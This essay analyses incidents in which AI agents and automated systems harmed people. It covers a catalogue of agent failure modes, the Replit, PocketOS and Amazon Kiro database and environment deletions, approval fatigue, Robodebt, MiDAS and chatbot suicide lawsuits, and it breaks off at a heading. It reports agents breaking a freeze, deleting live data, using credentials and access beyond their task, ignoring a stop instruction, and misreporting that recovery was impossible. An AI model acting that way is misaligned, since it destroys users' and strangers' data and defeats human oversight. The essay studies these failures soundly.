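*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents fail the people around them. The researchers searched two public databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records, for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and the words "agent" or "bot" in a record's title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against its news reports and dropped 255 because the system was not an agent, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure did not arise between the agent and people.

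Two of the researchers then described what had broken down in 200 of the remaining 695 incidents and grouped similar descriptions. After more than sixteen rounds of revision, they had 12 failure modes in three stages, and a single incident could show several of them. They coded autonomy as low if a person was involved in each of the system's contributions, and high if the system took the lead while the person delegated, approved or observed. Their definition of an agent is broader than the one above and includes chatbots and voice assistants.

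| Failure mode | Incidents at low / high autonomy | Example at low autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *During the interaction* | | | |
| Unclear agent role | 63 / 25 | Chatbots claimed to be licensed therapists | A support agent called "Sam" invented a company policy |
| Unclear provenance | 184 / 40 | ChatGPT credited invented articles to the Guardian | A coding tool allegedly reused code without mentioning its licence |
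| Limited visibility | 19 / 19 | A smart speaker sent a private conversation to an acquaintance | An agent tidying a desktop removed 15 years of family photos |
| Insufficient control | 45 / 36 | A smart speaker played loud music at 2 a.m. until police unplugged it | Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze |
| Boundary violation | 170 / 91 | An image tool lightened an Asian student's skin for a "professional" portrait | An agent told to find cheap eggs bought a dozen for about $31 |
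| *When something goes wrong* | | | |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 / 38 | A consultancy's report to a government contained invented references | An agent wrote an access check backwards, and over 170 apps used it |
| No timely intervention | 6 / 54 | A phone alert named a darts champion before the final | A Cursor agent deleted a database in nine seconds |
| Intervention or handoff failure | 25 / 17 | A chatbot continued sexual advances after users rejected them | An agent went on deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop |
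| No effective repair | 22 / 20 | A false accusation against a journalist returned after three days | An agent erased a whole drive, bypassing the recycle bin |
| *Over time* | | | |
| Accumulated behavioural drift | 43 / 13 | Microsoft's chatbot Tay became abusive within 16 hours | Customers talked a vending agent into giving away its stock |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 16 / 28 | An assistant still showed code that its owners had made private | Amazon's Kiro used an engineer's access to skip a second sign-off |
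| Unhealthy dependency | 49 / 5 | Users came to depend on companion chatbots | A Tesla driver held the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute stretch before a fatal crash |

All 12 modes occur at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. At low autonomy the problem is usually in the system's output, which a person may still be able to ignore or correct, whereas at high autonomy it is more often an action the system has taken.

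The counts cover only reported incidents, so they don't measure how often agents fail in use. Journalists favour dramatic stories, and companies rarely publicise failures they catch themselves. The catalogue also misses incidents in its own sources. When Wang and colleagues checked 280 records that their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the relevant ones.

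Wang and colleagues argue that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of its failures "rather than whether it produces one". Their data can't support this, because a failure mode counts as occurring at two levels of autonomy if there is a single incident at each, even if one level is a hundred times safer. They mainly conclude that a failure depends not only on the model but also on how much the agent does between points of human involvement. This is plausible, but many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots and speakers, and the high-autonomy cases tend to be more recent, as the researchers acknowledge. Better evidence for this conclusion comes from examining what the user could know, see, stop and undo in individual accidents.

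### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. He declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his permission. The agent then deleted the live database, which by SaaStr's account held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

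Lemkin didn't know that the version of the app he was testing shared a database with the live one. Software companies normally give each version its own database so that a botched test can't destroy real data. He learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

The freeze could not stop the agent because it was only text in the conversation, and nothing in Replit's system blocked forbidden commands. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters, but repeating an instruction doesn't enforce it. When Lemkin tried again to freeze the code on 20 July, the agent broke the freeze within seconds, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

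Lemkin reversed the deletion with Replit's rollback function, although the agent had generated a message that recovery was impossible. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge a claim that data cannot be recovered.

Much of the coverage dwelt on the agent's supposed confession, which included the words "I destroyed months of work in seconds." The confession is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the agent generated it afterwards in reply to questions, just as it generated the false claim about recovery. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. Users therefore need a log recorded independently of the agent to know what it did.

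Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, and its current documentation explains how to restore either. If the databases had been separate in July, the agent could have ignored every warning and still destroyed only test data.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when a login credential didn't match. The founder, Jer Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and also seemed to erase the backups, which were stored in the same volume.

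The agent had found an access token, which works like a password for programs, in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He blamed Railway for issuing tokens with unlimited powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token.

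Crane's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked to. Like Lemkin's freeze, these rules were text that the agent could fail to follow. Railway then carried out the deletion without asking anyone to confirm it. A person watching the screen would have had nine seconds at most to notice the command, work out that a string of letters and digits referred to the live database, and react.

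Step-by-step approval might have helped, because the command contained the word "delete" and the task didn't call for deleting anything. But that would have depended on Crane or a colleague still reading the requests closely by then.

Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but programs used a different channel, where deletion was immediate. Crane had to restore a three-month-old backup. Railway recovered the missing data on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware.

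A person could make the same mistake. Eleven days before the accident, a Railway customer trying to repair a database deleted the wrong live volume with the same command, according to the customer's support request, *PostgresSQL Volume lost*. In a related thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made through the website. After the PocketOS accident, Railway extended the delay to deletions made by programs. This was probably the best remedy available, because it protects against careless people as well as agents and doesn't require anyone to be alert when the deletion happens.

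### Amazon's Kiro and the second signature

In December 2025 an engineer at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, assigned the company's coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Wang and colleagues report that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which took a service in mainland China offline for roughly 13 hours. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but Kiro had the engineer's elevated access, which let it proceed without the second approval.

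The Financial Times broke the story with information from four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said that it could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said that only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, had gone down, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

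Amazon is right that the outage was small and that the permissions were at fault. But it involved both "user error" and "AI error", because the agent picked a drastic repair and the permissions let it go ahead. An engineer who deleted the environment by hand would at least have known about the deletion beforehand, and the rule requiring a second person existed to catch the first person's bad judgement.

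Calling the incident "user error" also blames an engineer who may not have known how much access they had. It is not publicly known whether the engineer saw the deletion coming or could have stopped it. Undoing it took 13 hours. Amazon had been pressing staff to use such tools, with a goal of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. A company that sets such a goal and also controls its employees' permissions is responsible for more of the result than "user error" suggests.

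### Approval fatigue

Making agents ask before every step may not prevent these accidents, mainly because of *approval fatigue*, the decline in people's attention as they approve many similar requests.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are especially tiring to oversee because the user has to get work done while also checking the agent, and each request for permission interrupts that work. To judge a command, the user has to keep in mind the plan, what the agent has already done and what the command would change. Agents produce this material faster than people can read it. They add that long reliance on automation erodes the skills that checking requires, which extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation to programmers. They sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". However, their paper is an argument based on other people's research, some of which concerns tasks such as essay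 writing rather than supervising agents.

Companies that sell agents largely agree about the fatigue. Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, say that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts. In *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, Hembree (2026) quotes Eric Brandwine, a security executive at Amazon, as saying that reviewers start well but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Hembree notes that Amazon has a commercial interest in this view, because agents are worth more to customers if they don't have to wait for people.

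The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of the commands are presumably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out how people respond to an unsafe command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

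Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore made them less likely to catch the command, but about five in six approved it even when they had seen few requests. They may not have recognised the danger, or may never have been reading closely.

An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so putting a human approver behind the check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

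These testers worked in a practice environment and had no code of their own to lose, so real users may well be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product. A full comparison would need the share of safe commands that the check wrongly blocks. Anthropic's data from real use are less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand, and if they do, the manual sessions include more of the work in which serious harm is possible.

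Poor human review can still be better than none. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a user catches 13.6% of those, the user has to answer about 74,000 requests to prevent one accident. At five seconds each, that takes about 100 hours. Preventing the accident is worth those hours if it would have destroyed a company's records, but not if it would have deleted a scratch file.

Many users have decided that approving every action isn't worth it. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about typed commands. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for most subscribers. In this mode, an automated check allows actions it judges safe and blocks those it judges risky. After a block, the agent looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions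 by hand again. Like selective review in hospitals and robotaxis, this works only if the software recognises the doubtful cases.

Mitchell and colleagues would rather help people pay attention, with pauses at important moments, training in the signs of fatigue, and rotation of overseers. The two approaches can be combined if agents ask only about actions that can't be undone. Anthropic estimated in a February study that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, a session with 250 requests would have only two. But it's hard to tell which actions are irreversible. Whether the deletion at PocketOS could be undone, for example, depended on Railway's rules for programs, which weren't visible in the command.

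Users object more often when asked to approve a plan instead of each command, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Many of those rejections probably concern preferences rather than safety. A plan also covers only what the agent intends at the start, and the PocketOS agent resorted to deletion after it ran into an unexpected problem.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

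In Anthropic's February study, experienced Claude Code users relied less on manual approval but interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they had not simply stopped paying attention. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times, where a *turn* is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.

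Anthropic interprets this as people changing strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is reasonable, since someone who interrupts must be following the work to some extent, and correcting an agent that has gone off course may be a better use of attention than approving one file change after another.

However, part of the increase in interruptions arises because users who have switched off permission requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. The total number of interventions may not have risen. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

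Most interruptions also aren't about preventing harm. In 32% of them, users supplied technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People watching an agent also need enough time to react, which nobody had at PocketOS. People were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on complex ones.

### People who never used the agent

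On the Saturday after the PocketOS deletion, customers arrived at car-rental offices to collect vehicles, and the staff had no record of their bookings. The customers had not chosen to use a coding agent and had no way to stop one. Wang and colleagues found other victims of this kind. An agent testing a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the place. Another agent published a post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. One of the apps with the backwards access check exposed 18,697 user records.

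Users can accept a risk to their own files but not on behalf of strangers. An agent's warnings, requests for consent and undo buttons appear on the user's screen, so the strangers in these examples never saw them.

Brandwine proposes that whoever deploys an agent should answer for what it does, even when nobody approved the particular step. This is sensible for outsiders, because it gives them someone to turn to. It could be unfair to users if it put all the blame on them, since Crane did not know what his token could do. But PocketOS owed the rental firms help repairing the damage whoever was to blame, because it had taken their money and let an agent work where it could reach their data. Crane spent that Saturday helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

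PocketOS could then try to recover its losses from Cursor and Railway. Railway could have prevented the accident most easily, because it had already built the 48-hour delay and only had to apply it to programs. A court could divide the fault among the companies, as the Miami jury did between Tesla and a careless driver.

If a user approves a command that causes serious harm, that approval is a much weaker defence for the vendor now that a leading vendor has published evidence that people approve most of the dangerous commands they are shown. A company that knows this can't reasonably treat a customer's approval as the main protection for other people the command could harm, who were never asked.

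## Robodebt and welfare debts raised without human checks

Many Australian welfare recipients learned of a government computer's mistake when a debt collector contacted them about money they did not owe, much as car-rental customers found out at the counter that PocketOS had lost its database.

The Australian government ran the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019. A computer program compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their tax records, and treated an unexplained difference as a debt. From September 2016 the whole process could run online, and if the recipient didn't reply, the program could raise a debt that no official had checked.

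Robodebt was a simple rule-based system whose central calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, notes that it was "not technically an AI system". It still bears on AI because officials accepted a number computed from incomplete records as proof, used it against hundreds of thousands of people, and left them to disprove it. An agency could do the same with a machine-learning model's prediction, and the error would be harder to expose because a claimant can't redo a model's calculation by hand.

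### What staff did before

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which paid them, had for years compared recipients' reports with tax data, but it used a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to demand evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. The table draws on its overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces.

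| Step | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the likeliest overpayments | 866,857 discrepancies from three past years, with more years added later |
| Checking the file | A compliance officer read it | A program compared the income figures |
| Explaining a discrepancy | The officer contacted the recipient and, if necessary, made the employer supply details | The recipient had to explain it online |
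| Averaging income | In limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic if the recipient gave no accepted explanation |

At the old pace, staff would have needed about 43 years to review 866,857 cases. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files it used to review in a year. The commission thought the old reviews had probably already recovered most of the money overpaid in those years. This means the government removed the investigators just as it moved on to cases where a real debt was less likely.

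### How averaging invents a debt

Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits, earning nothing. The person reports all this correctly. The tax office's record shows only that an employer paid A$26,000 during the year. Dividing that by 26 assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 when the person earned nothing.

Suppose benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. The program calculates that the person should have received 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450 less each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights on benefits, this adds up to a debt of A$5,850, although the person owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, another A$585.

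More generally, if the person earns *y* a fortnight for *w* fortnights and claims benefits for the rest of the year, the false debt under this rule is

(26 − *w*) × 0.5 × (*wy*/26 − 100),

as long as the average is above A$100 and the reduction is no larger than the benefit itself. At A$2,000 a fortnight, the false debt is largest for someone who works about half the year. Someone who works six fortnights would still get a false debt of about A$3,600.

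The result depends heavily on the dates the employer gave. The program spread the pay over that period, which was often the entire tax year even for a short job. If the employer in the example had recorded the 13 fortnights exactly, averaging would have produced the right answer. But it would still have failed for a casual worker whose shifts varied within that period. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme for the commission, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that students were especially exposed to these errors, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up.

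### Making claimants prove they owed nothing

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by requiring recipients to find evidence against a suspected overpayment, when officers had previously needed to find evidence for it. This reversal did as much damage as the averaging itself, because a recipient with complete payslips could often correct the false average.

Many recipients had no payslips. The department asked about jobs from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed and others wouldn't help. The scheme made recipients find the evidence, even though only the department had legal powers to get pay records from employers.

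The department also made it hard to ask for help. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. Other people checked the annual income figure in their letter, saw that it was right and confirmed it. Nobody had warned them that the program would then average it and raise a debt.

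Officials could have foreseen that many debts would be based on averaging, because only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

The department later defended averaging as the best available evidence when a recipient had supplied nothing better. People on benefits must report their income, and they know more about their own work than an official does, but these people had already reported theirs every fortnight. An annual total can show that somebody's reports deserve a second look, but neither the total nor an unanswered letter shows when the money was earned.

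### The legal advice

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set welfare policy, advised that the law required assessments to use actual fortnightly income and that averaging income might conflict with it. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said it would not. It didn't mention averaging, and it falsely said the method of assessing income would stay the same.

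By January 2017 the press was reporting many wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, was asking whether the scheme was lawful. The social services department obtained a new in-house opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", but the opinion cited no statute or case. The Ombudsman nevertheless reported in April that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used that report to answer critics for the next two years.

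An outside law firm, Clayton Utz, concluded in draft advice in August 2018 that averaging was unlawful. The department never had the advice finalised and did not act on it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income over exactly the same period. In November the government settled a court challenge called *Amato*, accepted a declaration that the debt in dispute was invalid, and stopped raising debts from averages alone.

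### Harm and compensation

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court judgment approving the latest settlement (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It deducted money from their current benefits, seized tax refunds and took money from bank accounts. The commission's totals are slightly lower.

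Some people whose debts were raised unlawfully turned out, on recalculation, to owe at least as much as the government had collected from them. But the debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so even those people couldn't tell what they owed or why.

The commission described families who received demands at Christmas and said the scheme "made many people feel like criminals". Press reports linked a young man's suicide to the scheme as early as the summer of 2016–17. Justice Beach wrote that there are many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt. The new settlement therefore lets people claim for a psychiatric illness they developed after someone close to them died, if the debt materially contributed to the death.

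In 2020 the government announced that it would refund the money it had collected through Robodebt and cancel the remaining debts. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest on the money taken. The Royal Commission later published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants used them to try to reopen the case, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility.

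The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. It is worth up to A$548.5 million on top of the first settlement, including A$475 million in compensation. People who had repaid money can take A$1,750 without proving further loss. People who had repaid nothing, or no more than they really owed, can take A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Justice Beach expected the last assessed claims to be paid by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the company that helped fund the litigation has since appealed over its own payout.

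Claimants had to register for this money. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will receive it, far fewer than the 381,000 whose money the government had taken. One objector told the court that vulnerable people were unlikely to realise they had to register. Justice Beach approved the settlement anyway, and on the whole it is a good one for the people who registered.

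### What happened to the officials

The public service investigated 16 people, and Austaxpolicy's *Australian Public Service Commissioner releases Robodebt Code of Conduct Inquiry report* reports that 12 had breached its code of conduct. Two of the 12, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had run the Department of Human Services. The APSC's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes* explains that Parliament had to change the law in 2024 to make clear that investigators could examine former department heads.

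Investigators found that Campbell had breached the code 12 times, including by allowing a culture in which staff could not get problems considered. They did not find that she had misled Cabinet. They faulted Leon for not passing on the Solicitor-General's advice quickly and for not stopping averaging. Leon said she stood by her actions to end the scheme, according to The Nightly's *Kathryn Campbell among 12 public servants found to have breached the code*.

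In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) found that two other officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues in the social services department while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither case went to prosecutors because, according to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* (2026), key admissions made during the investigation can't be used in a criminal trial. The public got a fuller account of what happened, but the chance of a conviction was reduced.

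The NACC cleared four others, including Morrison, who had become prime minister in 2018. It blamed the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading, according to SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*. The Royal Commission had been harsher, finding that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The two findings are compatible, since a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

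The Robodebt program did what its designers intended, and lawyers had warned them about it, so the case is not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described. The people the inquiries criticised had designed, approved or defended the scheme, whereas in a moral crumple zone the blame would have fallen mainly on junior staff.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, before Robodebt, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a similar system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to look for fraud. When an employer's records conflicted with a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, in some cases to an online account the person had stopped using. If the claimant didn't answer in time, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without any human review. Claimants alleged in a federal lawsuit that it also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks,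 much as Robodebt did with a year's earnings.

A fraud finding was more serious than an Australian debt. The agency could demand the benefits back plus a penalty of up to four times their value, then take the money from wages and tax refunds. Fraud also requires intent, which a conflict between two records can't prove.

The agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. It found that 93% of an initial group of 22,427 were wrong. The full review, completed in 2017, gave these results.

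| How the agency had found fraud | Cases reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

These rates are much better evidence than the 90% figure in the nH Predict lawsuit, because the review included people who had never appealed. However, they measure only how often people were wrongly found to have committed fraud, and some of those people may still have been overpaid by mistake.

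The agency refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for damages if it violated their right to due process. That October, the state agreed to pay a further $20 million.

### Does automation at least treat everyone alike?

One defence of automated decisions is that a program applies the same rule to everybody, whereas officials have moods and prejudices. The Royal Commission partly agreed. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the commission's report as saying that automation can improve "consistency, accuracy and transparency" when done well.

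It was unfair for Robodebt to apply one rule to everybody when the rule was accurate only for people with steady pay. Its errors fell on casual workers, students and people who had lost a job partway through the year, the people unemployment benefits exist to help.

Consistency did make the error easier to undo. Because the same mistake produced all of these debts, the government could identify and cancel them together once it admitted the mistake. If thousands of officials had each misjudged cases in their own way, somebody would have had to reopen every file. But a uniform error also reaches far more people before anyone corrects it.

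The other defence is that automation saves money. The government expected the 2015 package, most of it Robodebt, to save A$1.7 billion over five years. By 2023 the scheme had cost A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) gives a newer estimate of more than A$2.4 billion, which is roughly the sum of the two settlements and the full A$1.763 billion of unlawful debts. If the figure was calculated that way, most of it is money the government was never entitled to, and giving that up is not a cost in the usual sense.

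Human checks might have been affordable. If each of the first 866,857 cases had taken three hours to review at A$60 an hour (both invented figures), the reviews would have cost about A$156 million, against expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion. Careful staff would also have found many of the debts to be false, which threatened the savings more than the cost of the reviews did.

### Would a reviewer have helped?

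Sun summarises the commission's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop". But in 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, and its staff also raised debts from the tax data when a recipient didn't respond. In the earlier example, a reviewer whose job is to check that the program has followed the rule would confirm that A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000 and approve the false debt. In the arithmetic of review, *h* would be close to zero however alert the reviewer was.

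The Ombudsman made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It concluded that the system raised accurate debts from the information available to it, but that information was inadequate.

A reviewer doing the old compliance officer's job, who read the file, phoned the recipient and got pay records from the employer, would have seen that the person in the example had no income while on benefits. In Michigan, the error rate was about half as high where people had been involved, but 44% is still very high, which suggests that many of them weren't really investigating. The comparison is rough, since staff may have handled different kinds of cases.

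Even good reviewers would have been correcting an unlawful rule one case at a time, so somebody also needed the power to stop the rule. The lawyers who objected in 2014 understood the problem before the first letter went out, but Cabinet never saw their advice. The commission recommended that ministers receive, with each proposal, legal advice on whether it needs new legislation. For this kind of failure, that is probably a better safeguard than having another person approve each debt, and it costs far less.

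### What a working appeal needs

In a fully automated system, an appeal may be the first time a person looks at the case. Whoever hears the appeal therefore has to do the investigating that nobody did earlier. A right to appeal isn't enough if claimants can't use it, and as with the insurance denials, many people will never appeal.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear way to seek review, a plain-language explanation of how the automated process works, and publication of the rules so that independent experts can examine them. A useful explanation of a Robodebt would have shown the income assigned to each fortnight. The person in the example could then have seen A$1,000 listed against a fortnight without work and known at once what to dispute.

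The commission also recommended that collection should generally stop while a debt is under dispute. Seizing a poor person's tax refund can do harm that returning the money later doesn't repair. Some people who really owe money might appeal just to delay paying, but these debts were already years old, so a few more months would have cost the government little. The agency should also have to produce evidence of the debt at the appeal, because otherwise a person without payslips would lose again for being unable to disprove it.

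Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside Robodebt debts for people who appealed, because income averaging could not prove the debts. The department followed the tribunal's orders in those cases but went on averaging everyone else's income. An appeal by the department might have produced a more authoritative ruling against it, but it did not bring one. Other claimants couldn't cite the tribunal's decisions because it did not publish them at that level. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case.

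If 2% of the 433,000 people had appealed and all had won, about 8,700 debts would have been cancelled and more than 424,000 would have remained. Appeals can protect the rest only if a successful one leads the agency to check whether the same error affects other people. The commission therefore recommended that the agency tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the recommendations, some in principle, but promised only to consider the audit body.

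## Chatbots and users in crisis

When someone tells a chatbot about thoughts of suicide, no person reads the reply before it appears, though software may flag the conversation and staff may read it later. No official checked automated Robodebt notices before they went out either, but people who received a false notice at least had a reason to dispute it. Someone in crisis may take a harmful reply for good advice and never mention it to anybody.

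### Five layers of protection

OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT show how a company can combine several safeguards for these users.

| Layer | What it does | Does a person see the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model more likely to respond with sympathy and suggest professional help | No |
| Classifiers | Scan messages for signs of danger | No |
| Crisis messages | Show a helpline, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain | No |
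| Human review | Lets trained staff read a flagged conversation and ban the account | Yes, afterwards |
| Outside notice | Alerts a parent, a trusted contact or the police | Yes, at least before notice to a trusted contact or the police |

Classifiers can also change which model responds. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it says apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI also introduced alerts for parents that year. Since May 2026 adults have been able to name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if software and trained reviewers detect a problem, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

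In August 2025, OpenAI announced in *Helping people when they need it most* that a small team reviewed conversations in which users were planning to harm others, and might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

### The Raine lawsuit

OpenAI published that policy on the day the parents of Adam Raine sued the company. Adam, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot coached him, and claim wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring detected more than 200 mentions of suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI had technology to block users who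 sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used the chatbot, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he broke its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted selected parts of his chats without enough context.

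The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). He has a point about the terms of use. They are only written instructions, like the code freeze Lemkin typed to Replit's agent, and a teenager in crisis is among the people a company should least expect to follow them.

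The more than 100 suggestions to seek help are a better defence, because they are evidence that the model's training often worked. But they also mean that the danger was visible in the conversation each time, and that repeating the advice was not enough. A person could have reviewed the conversation after the tenth suggestion. That reviewer might also have been misled if Adam had presented his questions as fiction, so it is uncertain whether review would have saved him.

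No court has decided who is right. In February 2026 California's courts coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By December there were 33 before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence and prove that OpenAI was careless.

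### The Character.AI settlements

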